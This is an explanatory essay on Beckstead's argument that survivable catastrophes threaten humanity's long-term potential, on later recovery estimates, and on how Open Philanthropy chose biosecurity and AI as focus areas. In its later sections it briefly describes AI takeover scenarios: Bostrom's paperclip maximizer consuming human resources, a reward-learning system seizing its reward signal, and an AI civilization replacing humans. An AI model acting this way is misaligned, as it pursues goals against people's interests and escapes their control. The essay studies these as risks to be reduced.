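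Beckstead doubts that warnings carry over from one danger to another. People often cite the 1918 flu as a reason to prepare for pandemics, but it did little to make them prepare for nuclear war. Soeren Mindermann replied in the comments that the flu, unlike many other large risks, had not been a problem of global coordination. He suggested that a disaster caused by countries' failure to cooperate might make them better at cooperating in general. Beckstead answered that failures of coordination had probably played a major part in many terrible wars, and those wars didn't seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

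Beckstead thinks progress has been good overall, and that there are much less harmful ways to fix the problems of modern life than letting hundreds of millions of people die.

The argument about extra time is harder to answer. Beckstead thinks it is very difficult to prepare for a technology such as advanced AI decades before it arrives, while the quality of the people and institutions in charge will matter whatever happens. Mindermann pointed out that both might improve with more time. Someone who expects society to be unready might even see a level 1 event as the only route to a good outcome, because it could delay the technology by a few hundred years. Beckstead accepted that a delay could bring improvements, but saw no reason to think a disaster would slow technology more than it slowed social progress. His best guess was that civilization was on course to be reasonably well prepared,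 so a major disruption could raise the risks more than it could lower them.

Beckstead's answer therefore depends on how well things are already going. Someone who thinks humanity is heading for disaster with its most dangerous technologies should see less to lose from an interruption, and so should put q × f lower than Beckstead would. He acknowledged that his overall judgement would be hard to justify formally.

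### Later estimates

Luisa Rodriguez has made the most detailed attempt to quantify the prospects for recovery. In one study, she concluded that a collapse was unlikely to lead fairly directly to extinction, even if it killed 99.99 per cent of people and left 800,000. Survivors would live in scattered groups, and what killed one group would usually not kill others. She imagines a milder case with 800 groups of 10,000 people, each group with a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. She acknowledges that the true risk is higher if they aren't.

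Rodriguez's draft on long-term recovery, written in 2019 and 2020, starts from a collapse in which survivors lose both industry and agriculture. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows. She estimates that industry would then take an average of 10,000 years to follow if history ran again, or 90,000 if the first Industrial Revolution came unusually early. She guesses that surviving knowledge, materials and institutions would make the process 3 to 90 times faster. That shortens the 10,000-year estimate to between 100 and 3,700 years, and the 90,000-year estimate to between 1,000 and 33,000.

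To turn these times into a chance of recovery, she assumes that only natural extinction could prevent it. She takes the yearly risk to be 1 in 870,000, a limit that other researchers inferred from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The chance of surviving T years is then about e^(−T/870,000), which is 99.99 per cent for 100 years and 96 per cent for 33,000 years. She reports the latter as 97 per cent, so her range for the chance of regaining an advanced technological civilization is 97 to 99.99 per cent.

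If level 1 events are twenty times as likely as extinction, and failure to recover means losing everything, her range implies that the risk from level 1 events is between 0.2 and 60 per cent of the risk from extinction. Beckstead's claim that the two are roughly comparable looks reasonable at the top of that range, but at the bottom, level 1 events hardly matter for the long term. Even these figures may be too high for the danger she was studying, because many disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people wouldn't destroy industry and agriculture everywhere.

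The result is also sensitive to the extinction rate. Evidence from our own species alone gives a much looser limit of 1 in 14,000 a year. At that rate, the same formula gives about a 9 per cent chance of lasting 33,000 years, though her table gives 32 per cent.

When Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, she warned that it was incomplete and out of date, and that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when writing it, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

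Her figure also leaves out much of what worried Beckstead, because it counts only natural threats. He feared that survivors would still have dangerous weapons or would develop them again. If human-made dangers added a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, they would make little difference over 100 years, but over 3,700 years they would cut the chance of survival to about 69 per cent. Hunter-gatherers couldn't build such weapons, so this danger would be greatest after a shallower collapse, or late in the recovery from a deep one. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that her main remaining worry was a cycle in which humanity rebuilds, fails to control the same kinds of risk and collapses again.

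Her figure measures only the return of technology, so it also leaves out the risk of worse values, and a technologically advanced dictatorship would count as a success. She assumes that many of today's institutions and values would survive and speed up recovery by a factor of 5 to 10, a guess she calls very speculative. Beckstead's case rests largely on the possibility that those institutions and values wouldn't survive.

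Rodriguez is optimistic that the population would recover. In the Wiblin and Harris interview she calculates that if 90 per cent of people died, numbers could return to their previous level in about 100 years at the fastest growth rate ever recorded, 2.2 per cent a year, or in about 240 years at a rate more typical of farming societies. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023), later published as the chapter *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025), gives reasons to doubt that growth would resume, although it is about falling birth rates rather than catastrophes. Two-thirds of people already live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population stable. If the whole world settled at the recent American rate of 1.66 children per woman, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350. No country in the paper's historical data has fallen to low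 fertility and then returned to a rate high enough to stop its population shrinking.

Geruso and Spears argue that a smaller population would also find it harder to make progress. It would have fewer experts in specialized fields such as molecular biology. It would produce fewer new ideas, which everyone can use once someone has had them. And some protections cost the same however many people they protect. A 0.1 per cent tax on ten billion people would raise more money to deflect an asteroid than a 50 per cent tax on ten million equally rich people.

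These concerns apply most clearly to a disaster that leaves modern society intact. If survivors went back to subsistence farming, children might again provide economic support, and families might grow. If they kept modern cities, schools and jobs, they might also keep modern birth rates, and the population might never regain its former size. Alexandrie and Eden's models also allow for this outcome. So a milder disaster could be easier to survive but still cause a permanent loss of people and ideas, at least if people continue to do most of the inventing.

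William MacAskill, who advised Rodriguez on her research, is also fairly optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks survivors would probably rebuild even after an extreme loss of population, but he worries that we are using up the easily mined coal they might need.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who commented on a draft of Beckstead's post, is cautious about giving a number. In an interview in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), he says that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 per cent and others at only 10 per cent, and that there is very little evidence to decide between them. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he considers a collapse so deep that no civilization is left anywhere, as 15,000 years ago. He finds it hard to see how even a nuclear war could do that, and he is reassured that civilization arose independently more than five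 times. He would count such a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it left humanity more likely to die out than to rebuild.

But Ord acknowledges that this may be the wrong kind of collapse to focus on. Smaller collapses might pose a greater total risk because they are much more likely, even though humanity would be more likely to recover from them. He notes that Open Philanthropy was more concerned about a fall to a pre-industrial world, and that some people fear a society that reindustrialized would have different values.

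## How Open Philanthropy chose its focus areas, and why AI was an exception

Open Philanthropy had been ranking global catastrophic risks for more than a year when Beckstead published his post. Its staff judged each possible cause on three criteria: importance (how many people the problem affects and how deeply), crowdedness (how much work others were already doing), and tractability (how much a funder could realistically achieve). They preferred uncrowded, or "neglected", causes.

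In June 2014 Alexander Berger applied these criteria to catastrophic risks as a group in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. He thought the risks were important and uncrowded but probably hard to do much about. Many of the people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe haven't been born, so they can't hold today's institutions to account, and no group of people now alive would benefit enough to lobby for prevention. But humanity has little experience with such threats, and a funder would struggle to tell whether its work was reducing them. Berger tentatively concluded that the importance and neglect of these risks outweighed the difficulty.

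The case for the importance of catastrophic risks already depended partly on the long term. Berger estimated the expected deaths from natural catastrophes at perhaps hundreds or thousands a year, which is low for a global problem. Catastrophic risks seemed much more important to him because new technologies might make disasters more likely, and because a disaster might affect all future generations.

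He ranked human-made risks above natural ones. If our species had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting the 300,000 years it has (0.9³⁰). NASA had tracked 93 per cent of the nearby asteroids big enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe, which left a chance of about 1 in 100,000 or less that one of the others would hit Earth in the next century. Large volcanic eruptions were more worrying, at up to 1 per cent a century, but nobody could prevent them or predict them well. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology have existed for only decades, so history gives much less reassurance about them. Our species' long survival is also evidence only about extinction, since humanity could have lasted just as long while suffering many disasters that each killed a third of its members.

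Existing philanthropic funding counted against choosing climate change and nuclear weapons as focus areas. American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and seemingly tens of millions on nuclear security. Berger knew of no other catastrophic risk on which they spent more than single-digit millions.

Berger put biosecurity first, because natural pandemics were already a credible threat and engineered ones might later be worse. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but he knew of only one American foundation working on it. Geoengineering research and governance came second. Climate change might turn out much worse than expected, and solar geoengineering might be cheap enough for a small country to try alone, which could lead to conflict. Identifiable funding for this work was only about $10 million a year worldwide.

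AI came third, and Berger had doubts about it. Most academic AI researchers seemed unworried about powerful autonomous agents, and he was inclined to defer to them, although he hadn't seen a rigorous public defence of their view. Karnofsky added a note saying he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes justified work even if it had a fairly low chance of making a difference, and he guessed that people were doing little because they had neglected the problem rather than because they had good reason to wait.

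Berger picked these three partly because each might do harm so extreme that it would probably change civilization's long-term course substantially. He guessed that the chance of such harm in the next 50 to 100 years might be 1 per cent or more, without dividing that figure between extinction and survivable disasters. So Open Philanthropy was treating survivable disasters as a possible long-term threat fourteen months before Beckstead publicly explained why.

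### How AI became a major priority

In its March 2015 update, Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority and set out to hire a full-time specialist. The staff thought biosecurity was the risk on their list most likely to cause massive disruption to civilization, with the possible exception of AI. Some precautions would help against natural outbreaks soon and engineered ones later, and private donors might be able to influence much larger government budgets. Open Philanthropy put AI in a second group with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms, and projects that might help against several risks, such as making food supplies more secure.

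By then the staff no longer shared Berger's doubt about whether experts took AI risk seriously. They had paused their investigation when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with existential risks, would hold a conference on the subject in January. After the conference, many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for such research. These events made the cause more credible but also more crowded, and Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how much useful work would still lack funding.

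Nearly 300 teams applied for about $6 million in the Future of Life Institute's first grants competition. Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed applications and decided that strong proposals would otherwise go unfunded, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives two reasons, the quality of the extra projects and the chance to help a very young research field start well. Neither depends on whether civilization would recover from a survivable disaster. Beckstead took part in the decision, and GiveWell disclosed that he was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition. Beckstead also investigated a separate $100,000 grant, which Open Philanthropy made mainly to help the institute run a request for proposals.

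In September 2015, Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* that AI had become a higher priority. Interest in the field was growing so quickly that it might now need a full-time specialist, which the staff hadn't thought six months earlier. The search for a biosecurity specialist was also still a top priority, and Karnofsky regretted that the grant had taken time away from it.

The larger commitment came in May 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could meet this definition without matching people at everything. It would count if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other world-changing technology, and very probably if it could do most of the jobs people held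 in 2016 at similar cost.

Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. He relied mostly on long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been listing the main unsolved problems in the field. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, and one general advance might solve several of the problems at once. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were his friends and not a representative sample.

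In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky used these estimates to argue for making AI a major priority that year. On importance, he thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh a 90 per cent discount for the chance that transformative AI wouldn't arrive within 20 years. The risks were also neglected, since few people were working on them and most of those who were had little contact with mainstream AI research. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, but by 2016 he thought researchers could already study some of the relevant technical problems, such as how to prevent a system that learns from rewards from seizing control of the reward signal. The timing mattered because philanthropy often takes decades to produce results. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible,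 he would have kept AI as a focus area but given it less priority.

This case doesn't depend on Beckstead's argument about recovery. Karnofsky says that misuse of AI could have permanent effects, and he uses Open Philanthropy's broad definition of a global catastrophic risk. But he doesn't ask whether civilization would rebuild after a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people, and his conclusion would be the same even if recovery were certain.

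### How much the post influenced these choices

Open Philanthropy had ranked the risks at least twice before the post appeared in August 2015, so the post can't have led to those rankings, and Beckstead didn't suggest that it had. He opened by saying he was writing to help some readers understand the assumptions behind the work. He also said that several colleagues broadly shared his views, which had informed their approach. He had worked at GiveWell before, so he may have influenced those colleagues in conversation, but it's hard to tell how much.

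The assumption made a practical difference for some risks, most clearly geomagnetic storms. Beckstead thought there was essentially no chance that one could cause extinction, so a funder with a level 2 focus would have had little reason to study them. But Open Philanthropy had a consultant, David Roodman, write a full report on them and considered paying for research on sturdier electrical grids. The assumption probably had little effect on whether Open Philanthropy took up AI, because donors who cared only about extinction already tended to put AI first.

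The argument bears most directly on the funder's work in biosecurity. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said in a 2017 talk that it was concerned with biological disasters that could threaten civilization's long-term future, which probably meant deaths in the hundreds of millions or even billions. She called outbreaks such as Ebola and Zika terrible for their victims but didn't expect the funder to focus on risks of that size. A level 2 focus would have set the bar far higher, at diseases that might leave no survivors. Even the lower bar was unusual, because until very recently, Zabel said, people in the field had treated discussion of more than a million deaths as somewhat taboo. A 2018 EA Global talk, *Open Philanthropy Project biosecurity update*, described the same target as risks that could "derail or destroy" civilization in the long term.

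In the academic paper *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017), Palmer, Tiu and colleagues also cited Beckstead's reasoning to support a broad focus, because nobody knows which biological risks, alone or in combination, could lead to long-term disaster. They thought deaths were probably not the best measure of harm, because a disease that disabled people for years might do more damage than one that killed them, and a series of smaller outbreaks might add up to a catastrophe. Beckstead defined his level 1 events by deaths, which would leave out many such cases.

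*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, another paper from 2017, is more favourable to work on preventing extinction. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that reducing the risk of extinction from bioweapons would probably cost between ten cents and tens of dollars for each year of life saved, if future lives count. They thought this might be far better value than many existing biosecurity measures. Beckstead's argument would narrow that difference in value, since a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity might also lead to the loss of future lives. Millett and Snyder-Beattie didn't want funders to spend everything on preventing extinction either, partly because much of that spending helps against both kinds of disaster.

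### Why AI didn't fit the argument

Beckstead was confident that pandemics and nuclear war were much more likely to cause survivable disasters than extinction. He was less sure about AI. He thought deliberate misuse of advanced AI was arguably more likely than extinction caused by a very powerful agent with misaligned values, meaning goals that conflict with what people want. But he called this his most debatable example and allowed that, with AI, survivable disasters and extinction might be about equally likely. If they are, and humanity would probably recover from misuse, extinction accounts for most of the expected loss, as in the earlier worked example, where it counted twenty times as much.

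That same month, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gave weight to both dangers. The staff took much of the argument about losing control of AI from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined an AI that runs a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Such an AI would understand what people wanted, but it would still pursue the wrong goal its designers had specified, and would harm people by taking the resources they needed to live.

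GiveWell found much less analysis of misuse. Governments might use AI to sift vast amounts of surveillance data, attackers might use it to break into computer systems, and armies might use it to plan or run operations. Even the expectation that a rival country would gain that kind of military advantage might upset nuclear deterrence. Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI.

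GiveWell's staff thought misuse seemed "potentially as important" as loss of control, and they left the relative size of the two risks for further research. Beckstead made a weaker claim, saying only that misuse was arguably more likely. To matter as much for humanity's long-term potential, misuse would also have to do lasting damage often enough, or badly enough, to match the losses from extinction.

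AI might change the long-term future without killing many people. A dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone and suppress all opposition could last for centuries with a death toll far below the level 1 threshold. Neither of Beckstead's two levels covers this outcome, and he described misuse of AI as a level 1 event "or perhaps a negative trajectory change". In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he mentioned a talk in which he had recommended thinking about AI in terms of long-term technological or cultural "lock in" rather than as a global catastrophic risk. Lock-in happens when early choices about a technology or culture become very hard to reverse. On this view, the number of deaths matters less than who controls advanced AI and what values they or the AI have.

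Shulman raised a related problem in a comment on Beckstead's post. A plague that killed everyone would also end technological civilization, but an AI that took over could keep civilization going without humans. Shulman thought an AI catastrophe was substantially more likely to end humanity than to end technological civilization. The great long-run loss would then come from an AI civilization that was much less valuable than the alternative, or that also failed to survive.

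This changes the comparison with level 1 events, because the formula assumes that extinction loses everything. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI civilization realized a fifth of the value humanity could have achieved. A 5 per cent chance of an AI takeover would then carry an expected loss of 4 per cent of that value. Someone who saw no value in a civilization without people would still put the loss at 5 per cent, and someone who expected that civilization to contain terrible suffering might put it higher. Evidence about how human survivors rebuild farms and factories can't settle which of them is right.

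Beckstead said three times in the post that he and his colleagues planned to discuss the AI question further. The closest thing to that follow-up is Open Philanthropy's *Differential technological development*, a blog post on whether faster progress in AI would increase or reduce the risk of extinction. Its model uses a 2008 survey of people at a conference on catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, of which AI accounted for 5 percentage points. If safe advanced AI removed the other dangers, getting it five years earlier would cut the risk from them by about 0.8 percentage points. The risk from AI would have to rise by more than 16 per cent of its original size to cancel that benefit.

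But this model covers only extinction, and the post lists the omission of survivable catastrophes as a limitation. Including them could change the result considerably. Beckstead thought survivable disasters threatened humanity's potential roughly as much as extinction from the same non-AI causes. If he was right, and safe AI removed these disasters too, the benefit of getting AI five years earlier would roughly double, and the risk from AI would have to rise by about 33 per cent to cancel it. The post doesn't address Beckstead's own question about AI, which was how likely misuse is compared with extinction.

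Karnofsky discussed both dangers in 2016 but didn't settle that question either. He expected people to take precautions, so he doubted that a globally catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought it might be likely enough to matter given the stakes. He called the potential damage from misuse "nearly limitless". He planned to support technical research on accidents and policy research on misuse, and hoped that progress on the technical research would show how much attention misuse needed. So the funder chose to work on more than extinction in AI too, as Beckstead would have wanted, but its reason was how much harm misuse could do, rather than doubts about recovery.

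In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed four programmes on its website under global catastrophic risks: biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, potential risks from advanced AI, forecasting, and building capacity for work on such risks. Biosecurity and AI had been on Berger's list in 2014. Geomagnetic storms and geoengineering, his second choice, no longer had their own programmes. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still publishes the August 2015 report on AI, with a note at the top that it has updated its thinking on the subject.
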